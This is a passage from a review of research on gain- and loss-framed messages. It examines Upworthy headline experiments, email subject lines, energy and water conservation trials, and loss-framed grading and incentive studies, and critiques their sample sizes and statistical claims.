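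Most studies have far too few people to test a moderator properly. If a gain message has an advantage of d = 0.3 for half the audience and none for the rest, a trial would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trials in the physical-activity review had an average of about 136 people, and the largest food study in Dolgopolova and colleagues' analysis had 433. A researcher who tests ten moderators that have no effect also has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result, so a moderator found by testing many candidates in a small sample is likely to disappear in the next study.

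Dolgopolova and colleagues use the moderator argument to explain why framing had no average effect on intentions to buy food. They cite a regression in which average intentions were 0.33 points higher in studies that tested a moderator. But as with their comparison of labels, higher ratings under both frames don't show that the effect of framing depends on the person.

The best test of a moderator is whether researchers can predict its effect. Rawal, Adjei and colleagues (2025) tried this with advertising in *Gain vs. Loss Framing in Rational and Emotional Appeals*. They cited a 2025 meta-analysis by Kim and Chen as evidence that the effects of gain and loss messages are "nuanced", and predicted that the better frame would depend on the advertisement's style. They divided 219 Americans among six versions, about 37 people per version.

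The researchers predicted that gain messages would produce better attitudes to the advertisement and the brand than loss messages when the advertisement relied on facts, and they did. They also expected gain messages to do better in advertisements that aroused negative emotions, but the frame made no significant difference. In advertisements that aroused positive emotions, they expected loss messages to do better, but gain messages did. The experiment measured attitudes, which seem to be an unreliable guide to behaviour.

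The effect of framing may also depend on the subject of the message. Preliminary results from a meta-analysis by Wache (2024), *The Effect of Message Framing on Pro-Environmental Consumer Behavior*, suggest that negative messages encourage sustainable consumption more than positive ones do, whereas positive wording did better for attitudes to food. Moderators may well exist, but to use them campaigners need to know which one applies to their audience. At present, the average effect for the same behaviour is usually a safer forecast, and for most health messages it is close to zero.

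## Headlines and email subject lines

Online publishers can test wording far more cheaply than a lender that posts letters, by showing randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story and comparing the click-through rates. The largest public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for emotional headlines.

### How a headline test works

Upworthy's editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising ones. When someone opened a page on the site, the software picked one of these headlines at random and displayed it, usually with a picture, as a link to the story. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. The site displayed the links 538 million times and readers clicked them 8.2 million times, an average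 click-through rate of about 1.5%.

One Upworthy test compared four headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons. "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, and "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had 0.83%. Most of Upworthy's tests were small, with each version displayed an average of 3,569 times, according to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on automating such tests. With that many displays, the two headlines would have had about 39 and 30 clicks, a gap that chance could easily produce. For two headlines with average click-through rates, the difference is significant only if one gets about 37% more clicks than the other.

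Editors also watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied. Stopping while one headline happens to be ahead exaggerates its lead, so a single test is unreliable. Researchers can get much better evidence by pooling thousands of tests to see whether a particular kind of wording tends to win.

The archive covers only one site, Upworthy, whose audience changed from day to day. Upworthy's staff believed that when a celebrity story spread widely, the celebrity's fans could temporarily make up most of a test's participants. Click-through rates also fell over the period, perhaps because readers grew used to the style.

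A fault probably affected about a fifth of the tests. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the number of people assigned to each version was often more uneven than random assignment would produce. Matias (2024) thinks the most likely cause was the cache, a service that stores copies of a page so that it loads quickly. The cache seems to have shown every visitor the same headline until the stored copy expired. Lunchtime visitors might then have seen one headline and evening visitors another, so a difference in clicks could have come from the audiences rather than the headlines.

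In a 2024 correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues advised researchers to leave out all 7,004 tests from that period when studying cause and effect. They also contacted the seven teams that had already published causal findings from the archive, who repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and found no material changes.

### What negative words did

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) wrote down their predictions for *Negativity drives online news consumption* before they received the main part of the archive, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They received 22,743 tests of about 105,000 versions, which had been shown more than 370 million times in total. After they removed tests with only one headline, such as those that varied just the picture, 12,448 tests remained.

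In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. The word counts were based on a standard dictionary's lists of positive and negative words.

Both figures are relative changes. If the click-through rate starts at 1.5%, a 2.3% rise takes it to about 1.535%, which is roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. To have a good chance of detecting such a small difference in one test, a publisher would need to show each headline about 1.9 million times. The gain might still be worthwhile for a large site, since it would add about 128,000 clicks over 370 million impressions.

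Robertson and colleagues also measured other features of the headlines. The table shows the estimated effect of increasing each feature by one standard deviation, from a baseline of 1,500 clicks per 100,000 impressions.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click | Change in clicks per 100,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% | +60 |
| Share of negative words | +1.5% | +22 |
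| Share of positive words | −0.8% | −12 |
| Share of moral words | −2.4% | −35 |
| Words linked to sadness | +0.7% | +10 |
| Words linked to joy | −0.9% | −13 |
| Words linked to fear | −0.7% | −10 |
| Words linked to anger | No clear effect | – |

Length and moral language mattered more than negativity. Fear words reduced clicks, although the researchers had expected words linked to fear and anger to attract them. "Negative" is therefore too broad a category for a writer to rely on, because a sad headline and a frightening one may have opposite effects.

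Robertson and colleagues go too far in describing the effect of negative words as causal. Random assignment shows that one complete headline attracted more clicks than another, but nobody inserted the negative words at random. A headline containing "awful" usually differed from its rivals in other ways too. The analysis adjusted for length and complexity, but not for how much of the story each headline revealed. Editors presumably also used negative words where they thought those words would help. The 2.3% figure describes the headlines that Upworthy's editors chose to test, so adding "awful" to another headline might not attract more clicks.

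### Counting words or judging meaning

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both original findings using the researchers' own code and new code written from the published description. They then used two large language models to rate how positive or negative each headline was based on its meaning, instead of counting words. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive headlines no longer attracted fewer.

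Word counts can easily misclassify a headline. The second most common "positive" word in the original analysis, with 746 appearances, was "pretty", which isn't positive in a phrase like "pretty awful". The result for positive words held when Robertson and colleagues tried other dictionaries and different ways of handling words such as "not", but all of these methods scored individual words.

In *Response to Replication Report*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2025) welcomed the re-analysis and called their main claim, which concerns negative language, highly robust. Its abstract does not mention positive words. The Upworthy evidence that negative headlines attract clicks is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that positive headlines reduce them depends on how researchers measure positivity.

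### Curiosity, pronouns and group identity

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) also used the archive, comparing 24,333 pairs of headlines in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. Headlines with pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they" did better, while those with "we" did worse. Negative emotion words and greater length also helped, in line with Robertson and colleagues' results.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a much wider range of ideas from psychology and industry advice. They measured features of each headline by computer, had people check that the measures captured the intended ideas, and compared click-through rates within each test. The features affected clicks overall, but earlier research and industry advice often failed to predict whether a feature would raise or lower clicks.

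One reason is that earlier research supports conflicting predictions. In a 2021 draft, Banerjee and Urminsky give the example "This is what happened when he said sorry!", which leaves readers wondering who "he" is and what happened. Some studies suggest that such gaps arouse curiosity, but others suggest that people find vague messages less credible.

How vague a headline should be may depend on the alternatives it is tested against. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 headline experiments and scored how concrete each headline was. When the other headlines were very vague, a more concrete one got more clicks. When the others were very concrete, making a headline more concrete reduced clicks. Always making headlines more specific, or always making them vaguer, will therefore sometimes make them worse.

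*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click-through rate by 4.3%, identity language (words that refer to social groups) alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so neither seems to strengthen the other much.

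Negative language about groups that readers did not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about their own groups. With a starting click rate of 1.5%, that means about 212 and 24 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions, respectively. However, naming a group also tells readers what the story is about, so the larger increase may partly reflect interest in the subject.

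In all of these analyses, negative language helped on Upworthy, but they use the same archive, so they are not independent replications. If Upworthy's readers were unusually responsive to negative headlines, every analysis would have the same problem.

### The same question on 398 other sites

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, combines more than 150,000 headline experiments from 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement. It increased engagement on some platforms and reduced it on others, and differences in story content did not explain the variation.

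Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect of negative language depends on what readers want. People looking for credible information tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them, and it made them less interested. But it could make a headline more appealing to people reading for enjoyment. This fits the evidence that frames lose their influence when listeners distrust the speaker's motives, although the headlines here also differ in content.

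Upworthy may have attracted the kind of reader who responds well to negative headlines. Its results are still useful for Upworthy, but a publisher with a different audience has no good reason to expect a 2.3% increase, or any increase.

Simple writing may be a safer choice. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) examined 7,371 headline experiments run by *The Washington Post* in 2021 and 2022, along with Upworthy's, and found that readers preferred simpler headlines. The result held at both publications, despite their different styles and the years between their tests, but two sites is still far fewer than the 398 in the study of negativity.

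### Negative words are not loss frames

Headline experiments do not test prospect theory, although people sometimes cite the popularity of negative headlines as evidence for it, on the grounds that losses attract more attention than gains. The main reason is that the headlines in a test are rarely equivalent. In one test, Upworthy used a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them, and another asking people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. The click-through rates were 0.92% and 0.21%, respectively, but only the first headline revealed what the story was about, so this is at most emphasis framing.

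Clicking on a story also involves no sure option or gamble. Finally, a negative word and a loss frame are different things. A word is negative because of its tone, whereas a loss frame describes an outcome as worse than a reference point. Either can occur without the other, as in these invented headlines:

| | With a negative word | Without a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | Cancel this awful subscription and keep $100 a year | Cancel this subscription and keep $100 a year |
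| Loss frame | Keep this awful subscription and have $100 less every year | Keep this subscription and have $100 less every year |
| Neither | The awful story behind a popular subscription | The story behind a popular subscription |

Counting negative words would separate the left column from the right, but prospect theory concerns the difference between the first two rows. Most Upworthy headlines resemble the bottom row. They describe something sad or outrageous that happened to someone else, and the reader loses nothing by scrolling past.

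Robertson and colleagues attribute their result to negativity bias, a general tendency to notice and remember bad things more than good ones. This bias concerns attention, whereas loss aversion concerns how people value outcomes, so someone who is not loss averse could still find bad news hard to ignore.

A publisher could test equivalency framing by running the same story under the headlines "9 in 10 patients survive this operation" and "1 in 10 patients die after this operation". A difference in clicks would be a genuine framing effect, but it would be attribute framing, which prospect theory does not explain well. Readers might also click on the second headline because it sounds more alarming, whatever they think of the operation.

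### Email subject lines

Email experiments can test frames more directly, because the sender chooses how the subject lines differ. In autumn 2017, a health clinic at a university in the American Midwest emailed 38,538 students about a stress-management programme. One subject line only told students what to do, another added a gain frame, and a third added a "non-loss" frame, which presents an action as a way to avoid something bad. Each student received one randomly chosen subject line for the first two months and one for the next two.

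Students were more likely to open emails whose subject line had only the instruction than those with an added frame. Open rates did not differ between the two frames, and no subject line affected how many students clicked a link inside. Adding a frame may have reduced opens by making the subject line longer or more like an advertisement.

Both framed subject lines in this experiment stated a benefit of acting, so despite its labels, the experiment did not compare a gain frame with a loss frame. A loss frame would have told students what might happen if they ignored the programme.

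Adding the recipient's name to the subject line has had better results. *Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*, from Chicago Booth, describes experiments by Navdeep Sahni, Christian Wheeler and Pradeep Chintagunta with a test-preparation company, the online marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University. Including the name increased clicks compared with leaving it out. This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because a name adds something to the message instead of rewording its content.

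*Do You Want $150 for FREE?*, a much larger University of Helsinki study published in the journal *Ampersand*, is weaker evidence about cause and effect. According to MarTech's *FREE! The email subject line rules that don't hold up*, the researchers analysed 31,812 marketing subject lines, which companies had sent a total of 4.6 billion times. Subject lines with promotional words such as "free" and "exclusive" had lower open rates. Words in capitals were associated with a fall of about 3.3% in open rates, and a single exclamation mark with a rise of nearly 4%.

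MarTech's account describes an analysis of sent emails and mentions no random assignment, so these figures are best treated as correlations. Companies may use "free" mostly in mass promotions that few people would open under any subject line, in which case the word itself might make no difference. The sample of 4.6 billion emails doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample makes open rates more precise but doesn't make the recipients of different subject lines comparable.

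The Helsinki researchers also found that shorter subject lines had higher open rates, whereas longer headlines got more clicks on Upworthy. Both findings could be right, because a phone may cut off a long subject line, and someone checking email may be looking for a reason to delete a message, while a visitor to Upworthy was already looking for something to read. A rule about length that works for headlines may not work for subject lines.

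### What happens after the click

The Upworthy archive records clicks but not whether people read the story, liked it or did anything afterwards. A headline that gets more clicks can still lead fewer people to finish the story. Suppose a publisher shows a link 100,000 times and gets 1,500 clicks, and 40% of those people, or 600, finish the article. If a negative word in the headline brings 35 more clicks but the share who finish falls to 39%, only about 599 people finish.

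Whether people keep reading also depends on the article itself, and testing the headline alone does not measure that effect. Research on about 35,000 pieces of online content found that whether people continued depended on how easy the text was to process and how emotional it was. Follow-up experiments suggested that emotional language keeps people reading partly by making them uncertain about what comes next.

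Sharing differs from clicking because other people can see it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) examined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and found that social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. This effect is far larger than the 2.3% increase in clicks on Upworthy, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Upworthy tests compared headlines for the same story, while the sharing study compared different stories. People may have shared the negative articles because the events were more important.

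Robertson and colleagues note that earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing, but neither increased clicks on Upworthy. They suggest that people share partly to show which group they belong to or to protect their reputation, whereas they usually click in private. If so, a publisher that picks headlines by click-through rate could reject the version readers would have been most willing to share.

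## Energy and water use at home

Saving electricity or water means doing many small things differently for weeks, unlike a click, which takes a moment. Meters record the result, so researchers can see whether a wording changes what households do and how long the change lasts. Some experiments vary the wording of a reward, while others vary a simple request or the reason given for saving.

### Rewards to earn or to keep

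In the summer of 2025, Austrian households played a four-week phone app game that rewarded saving electricity with lottery tickets. *Loss Aversion and Energy Conservation*, by Kirchler and Gottweis, reports the results for 1,233 households with smart meters. The researchers calculated each household's baseline from its average use over the previous eight weeks, adjusted for its normal ups and downs. A household earned one point for every 0.5% it went below its baseline in a week, up to 10 points. Each point was a ticket in a lottery with €3,000 in prizes.

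Households in the gain frame started with no points and earned them. Those in the loss frame started with 40 and lost up to 10 a week if they didn't save enough. Suppose a household has a baseline of 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a week and uses 57.6 every week, 4% less. In the gain frame, it has 8 points after one week and 32 after four. In the loss frame, it has 38 after one week and also ends with 32. A control group received the same feedback on its electricity use but no points.

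The loss frame reduced weekly electricity use by 7.7%, while the gain frame had a smaller effect that was not significant. The response began after households saw their first results and was strongest in the second week.

Only a comparison between the loss group and the gain group isolates the effect of the frame. Comparing the loss group with the control group tests the points, the lottery and the frame together, so these results don't establish that the loss frame worked better than the gain frame.

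Also, the difference between a significant effect and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Suppose the gain group saved 4%, and each comparison with the control group had a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The 7.7% saving would be significant and the 4% saving would not. But with the group sizes the researchers planned, the 3.7-point gap between the frames would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it could be due to chance.

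Kirchler (2025), in *The Power of Framing Loss Aversion and Energy Consumption*, registered the plan four days before the game began. It called for 1,300 households (500 in each frame and 300 controls, although one line lists 600 for the loss frame), with weekly electricity use as a main outcome. The reported sample and outcome closely match the plan. Its first question was whether loss framing leads to greater savings, which requires a direct test of loss against gain. The conference abstract reporting the results does not include this test, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check which comparison the researchers meant to rely on.

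Even if the loss frame did work better, loss aversion may not be the reason. The lottery was worth only about €4 per household on average, and Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts. Households in the loss frame also expected from the start to end up with more points. This could be a case of information leakage, in which someone who opens an app and finds 40 points already there may infer that most people keep most of them, and so aim higher.

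In *Pro-Environmental Incentives and Loss Aversion*, Ghesla, Grieder and colleagues (2019) tested tree planting as an incentive to save electricity in Germany. They worked with a utility that invited 35,000 customers by email, and 1,636 of them sent in usable meter readings. All 1,636 received weekly tips on saving electricity, and three of the four groups also had a goal of using 5% less for a month. In the gain frame, the utility promised to plant a tree if the household reached the goal. In the loss frame, it promised a tree for taking part but would not plant it if the household missed the goal.

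During that month, the loss group used 5.0% less electricity than the control group, and the gain group used 2.1% less. But the gain group had been using slightly more than the others before the experiment started, which hides part of its saving. The researchers' regressions adjust for earlier use, and they bring the two frames closer together:

| Saving compared with the control group | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
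|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.9 points |
| Adjusted for earlier use | 3.7% | 4.5% | 0.8 points |
| Adjusted, with outliers removed | 3.1% | 4.2% | 1.1 points |

With outliers removed, the gain and loss groups both differed significantly from the control group but not from each other. The gap between them was about 0.13 kWh a day, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 kWh. The article calls this gap marginally significant in one passage, but its p-value was above 0.10 in the article's own tests. The experiment is fair evidence that a goal combined with a tree saves electricity, but weak evidence that the loss frame adds anything. It also suggests that people tolerate a mild loss frame, since 11.3% of the loss group and 9.5% of the gain group dropped out during that month, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

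Onuki and Otaki compared the two frames directly in *How Gain- and Loss-Framed Incentives Affect Water Usage Behavior*. They ran their experiment in Kosai, Japan, where smart meters record water use hourly. For two weeks in autumn 2024, households could receive up to about 2,000 yen ($13) for using a smaller share of their water at peak times. The 117 households in the gain frame earned 84 yen for each percentage point by which their morning-peak share fell below 20%. The 114 in the loss frame lost 84 yen for each point above 15%, up to 420 yen. A household with a morning-peak share of 17% would get 252 yen in either frame. The evening peak had a similar scheme with larger amounts.

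Onuki and Otaki concluded that the loss frame worked better, but the two groups differed significantly at only three of 24 hours. The loss group used more water at 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. and less at 7 a.m., the only peak hour of the three. With 24 tests, chance would produce about one false positive, and the 7 a.m. result (p = 0.010) would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Both groups also shifted their use compared with other households in the district, but those households had not volunteered, so the difference may partly reflect who signed up.

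### Stickers and letters

*Evaluating the Effect of Framing Energy Consumption* (2021) describes a test of messages without any reward in a women's dormitory at a Japanese university, where 330 students paid a flat fee for utilities, so turning down the heating saved them no money. In December 2018, they received stickers for the remote controls of their air conditioners, which also heat the rooms. The loss sticker indicated that higher temperatures would hurt the environment, the gain sticker that lower temperatures would protect it, and the neutral sticker only that the temperature would affect it.

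The researchers found no detectable difference in energy use between students who received the loss, gain and neutral stickers. This is weak evidence that such messages never work, because only 28 of the students' 84 shared units received each sticker, and the researchers could not check whether anyone had put the stickers on or looked at them. They thought a more noticeable message and a larger sample might be needed.

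Such tests are rare. The dormitory researchers cite a review of 61 studies of environmental framing, of which only seven measured behaviour. Only one of those seven measured energy use, and it combined the loss frame with other changes. *Reducing Light Use With Gain- and Loss-Framed Prompts* (2026), on field experiments with lights switched by hand, notes that earlier light-switching studies had not tested messages about the energy gained or lost.

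*The Behavioralist as Policy Designer* (Hahn, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger direct test of a loss message, which the researchers ran with the water utility in San Antonio, Texas. The utility wrote to 23,282 households that used a lot of water and offered them a $100 rebate on drought-resistant plants. The gain letter began "You can have a FREE $100 landscape coupon", and the loss letter began "Do not lose your chance to have" the coupon. About 5,800 households received each version. Two more groups received letters that also compared their water use with that of the average home, one in the gain wording and one in the loss wording. Every household received a letter, so the researchers used the gain letter as the baseline for testing the loss wording.

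The loss letter had different effects on the three outcomes:

- **Requesting the rebate:** 105 households did so after the loss letter and 90 after the gain letter, a difference that was not significant.
- **Using the rebate to buy plants:** 35 households did so after the loss letter and 17 after the gain letter, which was significant.
- **Total water use:** there was no significant difference over the following nine months.

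The last two results are compatible. Hahn and colleagues cite an estimate from Phoenix that households with dry landscaping use about 20% less water. If the 18 extra households each saved that much, average use among the 5,800 would fall by about 0.06%, far too little to detect.

It is harder to explain why the wording would affect purchases but not requests, because people request the rebate soon after reading the letter and buy the plants later. By contrast, the letter that combined the loss wording with a comparison to other homes raised requests by 36%, but its increase in purchases was only marginally significant. Only the comparison without the loss wording significantly reduced water use, by 1.4%. Purchases doubled after the loss letter, but only from about 0.3% of households to 0.6%, and the researchers tested several letters on several outcomes. A utility would need to repeat the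 experiment before counting on that increase.

### Money, climate or health

Other experiments change the reason for saving, for example from money to pollution. These are emphasis frames, so they do not test description invariance.

Andor, Gerster and Peters (2022), in *Information campaigns for residential energy conservation*, tested such messages on more than 120,000 customers of two German utilities. Treated households received four letters over a year with tips such as replacing an old refrigerator. Some letters gave the savings in euros, some in kilograms of carbon dioxide (CO₂), and some in both. The control group received no letters. The table shows the change in electricity use over two years, with margins of error in percentage points.

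| Savings stated in | Large utility | Small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Money | −0.07% (± 0.4) | −0.8% (± 1.2) |
| CO₂ | −0.18% (± 0.4) | −1.6% (± 1.3) |
| Both | +0.03% (± 0.4) | Not tested |

At the small utility, only the CO₂ letters had a significant effect, but as with the Austrian result, this doesn't show that they worked better than the money letters. The gap between the two was 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5, so the true difference could be zero or more than 2 points. At the large utility, the margin of error on the gap was only about 0.5 points, so any difference between the two reasons must have been small there.

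Asensio and Delmas (2023), in *The Dynamics of Behavior Change*, found much larger effects among 118 households in a Los Angeles housing complex for graduate students. Two groups received weekly emails and an online display of their electricity use by appliance. Their messages compared their use with that of efficient neighbours. One group was also told what the difference would cost or save them in a year, while the other was told how many pounds of air pollutants it added or avoided and reminded that such pollution contributes to childhood asthma and cancer. A control group received only normal bills.

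Savings peaked at about 22% within eight hours in the health group and at about 16% after a week in the cost group. After about seven weeks, the cost group's savings were no longer significantly different from zero, while the health group's were still 8–10% at the end of the 100 days. Each estimate covers the whole period since the first message, so the 8–10% includes the large savings of the first days, and the health group may have been saving less than that by the end.

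These figures are also comparisons with the control group, and the messages differed in more than the reason they gave for saving. For a typical two-bedroom flat, the possible saving was about $79 a year or 979 pounds of pollutants. A household that learns it could save about $1.50 a week may reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort. The cost message could have lost its effect because households learned how little they would save, rather than because money is a poor motive.

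Sample size could explain part of the conflict with the German letters. In the two German experiments, the change in a household's electricity use from one period to the next had a standard deviation of roughly 20%, mostly for reasons unrelated to the messages. If households in Los Angeles varied as much, a trial with 40 in each group would need a difference of about 9 percentage points to reach significance. Six months of earlier data may have made the Los Angeles trial more sensitive, but a trial of this size can detect only large effects, and chance often inflates the effects it detects. Asensio and Delmas analysed 374 million meter readings, which measure each household's use very precisely, but only 118 households took part. For comparison, Andor and colleagues cite savings of 0.5% to 3.3% from reports that compare households with their neighbours.

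The length of the measurement period explains less of the difference in results. Andor and colleagues measured electricity use over whole years, which would dilute a short-lived effect, but a 9% saving that lasted 100 days and then vanished would still average about 1.2% over two years. They would have detected a difference of that size between the money and CO₂ letters at the large utility.

A more likely explanation is how people received the messages. The Los Angeles households had volunteered and could watch their own electricity use change on a screen. The German customers did not know they were in an experiment. They received general tips by letter four times a year, and some probably never opened the letters. The health message also mentioned sick children, whereas the German letters mentioned only CO₂.

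Savings also differed by location. The two German utilities sent letters with identical content at the same time, but the average saving was about 1.2 percentage points larger at the small utility, a significant difference. Andor and colleagues found that customers' earlier electricity use, their tariffs, and the income, unemployment and population density of their neighbourhoods did not explain the gap. A forecast for the large utility based on the small utility's results would have predicted a saving of about 1.2%, but the actual saving was close to zero.

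Forecasts should also account for people who never take part. Only 4.7% of the customers invited to the tree experiment supplied usable readings. If each of those households cut its electricity use by 5% and nobody else changed theirs, total use among everyone invited would fall by about 0.2%.

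## Grades, test rewards and pay

In the Austrian electricity game, some households started with 40 points and lost points if they saved too little. Teachers can do the same with marks, and employers with wages. In both cases, researchers can offer the same rewards in the gain and loss versions, then measure how much people produce.

### The same pay under two contracts

Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, compare two ways of paying by results. A gain contract pays $1 for each unit a worker produces. A loss contract promises a sum for reaching a target and takes off $1 for each unit short. With a target of 20 units, the pay is:

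| Units produced | Gain contract | Loss contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 − $20 = $0 |
| 15 | $15 | $20 − $5 = $15 |
| 20 | $20 | $20 |
| 25 | $25 | $20 |

The two contracts pay the same up to the target, so standard economic theory predicts equal effort. The gain contract pays more above the target, so a fair test needs a cap on that contract or a target that few people pass.

Loss aversion predicts more effort under the loss contract, provided workers come to think of the $20 as theirs. Suppose a worker has made 15 units and is deciding whether to make another. Under the gain contract, the extra unit raises a gain from $15 to $16, which adds 0.63 in subjective value with the 1992 parameters. Under the loss contract, it cuts a loss from $5 to $4, which adds 1.65, about 2.6 times as much. Output would rise by a far smaller factor if the worker is already near their limit.

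With a λ of 1, which is a safer assumption for small amounts, the sixteenth unit is worth 0.73 under the loss contract, only slightly more than the 0.63 it is worth under the gain contract. For a worker who has made five units, the gain contract is the stronger incentive (the next unit is worth 0.72, against 0.64 under the loss contract), because the value function is flatter far from the reference point. Without loss aversion, a loss contract should help only people who are more than halfway to the target.

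### Grades that start full and fall

A university instructor can start students at zero and add marks, or start them at full marks and subtract. Apostolova-Mihaylova, Cooper and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneous Gender Effects Under Loss Aversion in the Economics Classroom*, tried both at the University of Kentucky. An earlier draft with the same title, by Apostolova, Cooper and colleagues (2013), describes the design. Two instructors each taught two sections (separate classes taking the same course), one with ordinary grading and one "loss" section in which students began with all 500 points. Students in the loss sections could go online and watch their grade fall from 100%.

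Average final grades did not differ significantly between loss-framed and ordinarily graded sections. Men scored 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points higher under loss framing than comparable men under ordinary grading, while women scored 3.6 to 4.4 points lower. The estimate for women is shaky because the draft's sample of 176 students included only about 54 women.

In *Loss Aversion And Student Achievement*, McEvoy (2016) found that students in a statistics course earned higher grades under loss framing, after adjusting for other influences on performance, but called the result preliminary.

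*Improving Student Performance Through Loss Aversion* (Smith, Shrader and colleagues, 2019) reports a quasi-experiment at a Midwestern business school that compared pairs of sections of the same course taught by the same instructor. Among 148 students in two courses that followed on from an earlier one, those in the loss-framed sections scored 3.5 points higher after adjustment for earlier grades and other characteristics. The difference was 4.2 points among the 128 students who also had college-entrance test scores, and 2.6 points among 217 students in four courses.

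These gains depend on the adjustments, because the raw difference across the four courses was close to zero. In macroeconomics, the loss section averaged 88% and the ordinary section 82%. In microeconomics, the loss section did worse, but its students had started with lower grades. Adjusting for such differences is sensible, but it cannot remove every difference between two classes. With one pair of sections per course, the higher scores of a few unusually keen students could look like an effect of the grading.

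However, at least one experiment found that students did worse under loss framing. Smith and colleagues cite this 2012 study by Bies-Hernandez, which did not adjust for ability.

### The Budapest experiment

Ertl, Holb and Bakó (2026), in *Learning to win by fearing to lose*, report a field experiment in a compulsory macroeconomics course at Corvinus University of Budapest. They concluded that loss framing improved performance all semester, without the effect diminishing. Ertl (2025), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, gives the details in an earlier version. The researchers assigned 14 weekly practical classes to three kinds of grading and analysed the results of 321 students. Throughout the course, one group gained points and another lost them, while a hybrid group gained points during the semester, then started the final exam with full marks and lost points from there.

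On the best three of four semester tests, students who were losing points scored 4.9 percentage points higher than those who were gaining them. On the final exam, the difference was 7.9 percentage points. The exam result is more convincing because the exam was multiple choice and everyone sat it at the same time, whereas teachers marked the open-ended semester tests knowing which group each student was in.

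Thirty students scored zero on the exam, which Ertl treats as dropping out, and 25 of them were in the gain group. Leaving them out reduces the difference from 7.9 points to 5.2. If loss framing kept students on the course, 5.2 leaves out part of its benefit, but 7.9 is too high if the gain classes happened to contain more students who were going to leave anyway.

The classes seem to have differed in ways the adjustments did not remove. The gain and hybrid groups had the same grading until the final exam, so the loss group should have led both by about the same amount. Instead, it led the gain group by 2.7 points and the hybrid group by 11.3. That 8.6-point gap is larger than the effect the researchers found on the exam. Ertl suggests that the hybrid group may have attracted different students.

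The experiment also used the hybrid group to test whether the effect fades. Students in that group first met loss framing at the exam, while the loss group had been graded that way since February. If students respond to loss framing mainly because it is new, the hybrid group should have scored higher. Instead, the loss group scored 5.5 points higher, or 2.1 points after adjustment for semester results. Neither difference was significant, and each has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the effect could have weakened by several points without the experiment detecting it. One semester is also weak evidence of what would happen if every course used this grading.

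Neither Smith and colleagues nor Ertl found a significant gender difference. But in their estimates, as in those from Kentucky, women benefited less than men from loss framing, by 1 to 4 points in the Midwest and about 5 points on the Budapest exam. A modest difference is therefore still possible, although women in Budapest seemed to benefit too.

Higher marks may also reflect a change in how students take tests. In an experiment by Wagner, German school pupils who stood to lose points answered more questions, which Wagner interprets as taking more risk. A student who guesses instead of leaving a blank can score higher on a multiple-choice exam without having learned more. In the same experiment, loss framing also reduced motivation among low performers.

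### Cash and trophies for pupils

In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) announced a reward only moments before a test, so that it could affect pupils' effort but not what they had learned. More than 5,700 pupils in and around Chicago took computer tests that did not count towards their grades. Some were offered $20, or a trophy costing about $3, for beating their previous score. Pupils in the loss frame received the reward before the test, kept it beside them, and had to give it back if they did not improve.

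| Reward handed over or kept straight after the test | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Trophy | 0.044 | 0.115 |

The figures are improvements over pupils who were offered nothing, measured in standard deviations of the test score. Both rewards did better in the loss frame, but neither difference was statistically significant. The last of the five waves, which supplied more than half of the data, showed almost no effect of any reward. Levitt and colleagues checked that wave for errors, found none, and had no convincing explanation for the result.

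Their other findings suggest that timing matters more than the frame. Rewards that pupils would receive a month later had no detectable effect, even when the experimenters handed them out before the test and collected them afterwards. Holding the $20 may also make pupils more confident that the unusual offer is real, so even if the loss frame does work better, loss aversion may not be the reason.

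### Bonuses for teachers

Many of the same researchers tried a similar scheme on teachers at nine schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*). Bonuses depended on how much a teacher's students improved compared with similar students at other schools. Teachers in the gain frame received the bonus at the end of the year. Those in the loss frame received a lump sum at the start and had to return some or all of it if their students fell short. Teachers with the same results ended up with the same bonus under either frame.

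| Effect on mathematics scores, in standard deviations | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.10 | 0.234 |
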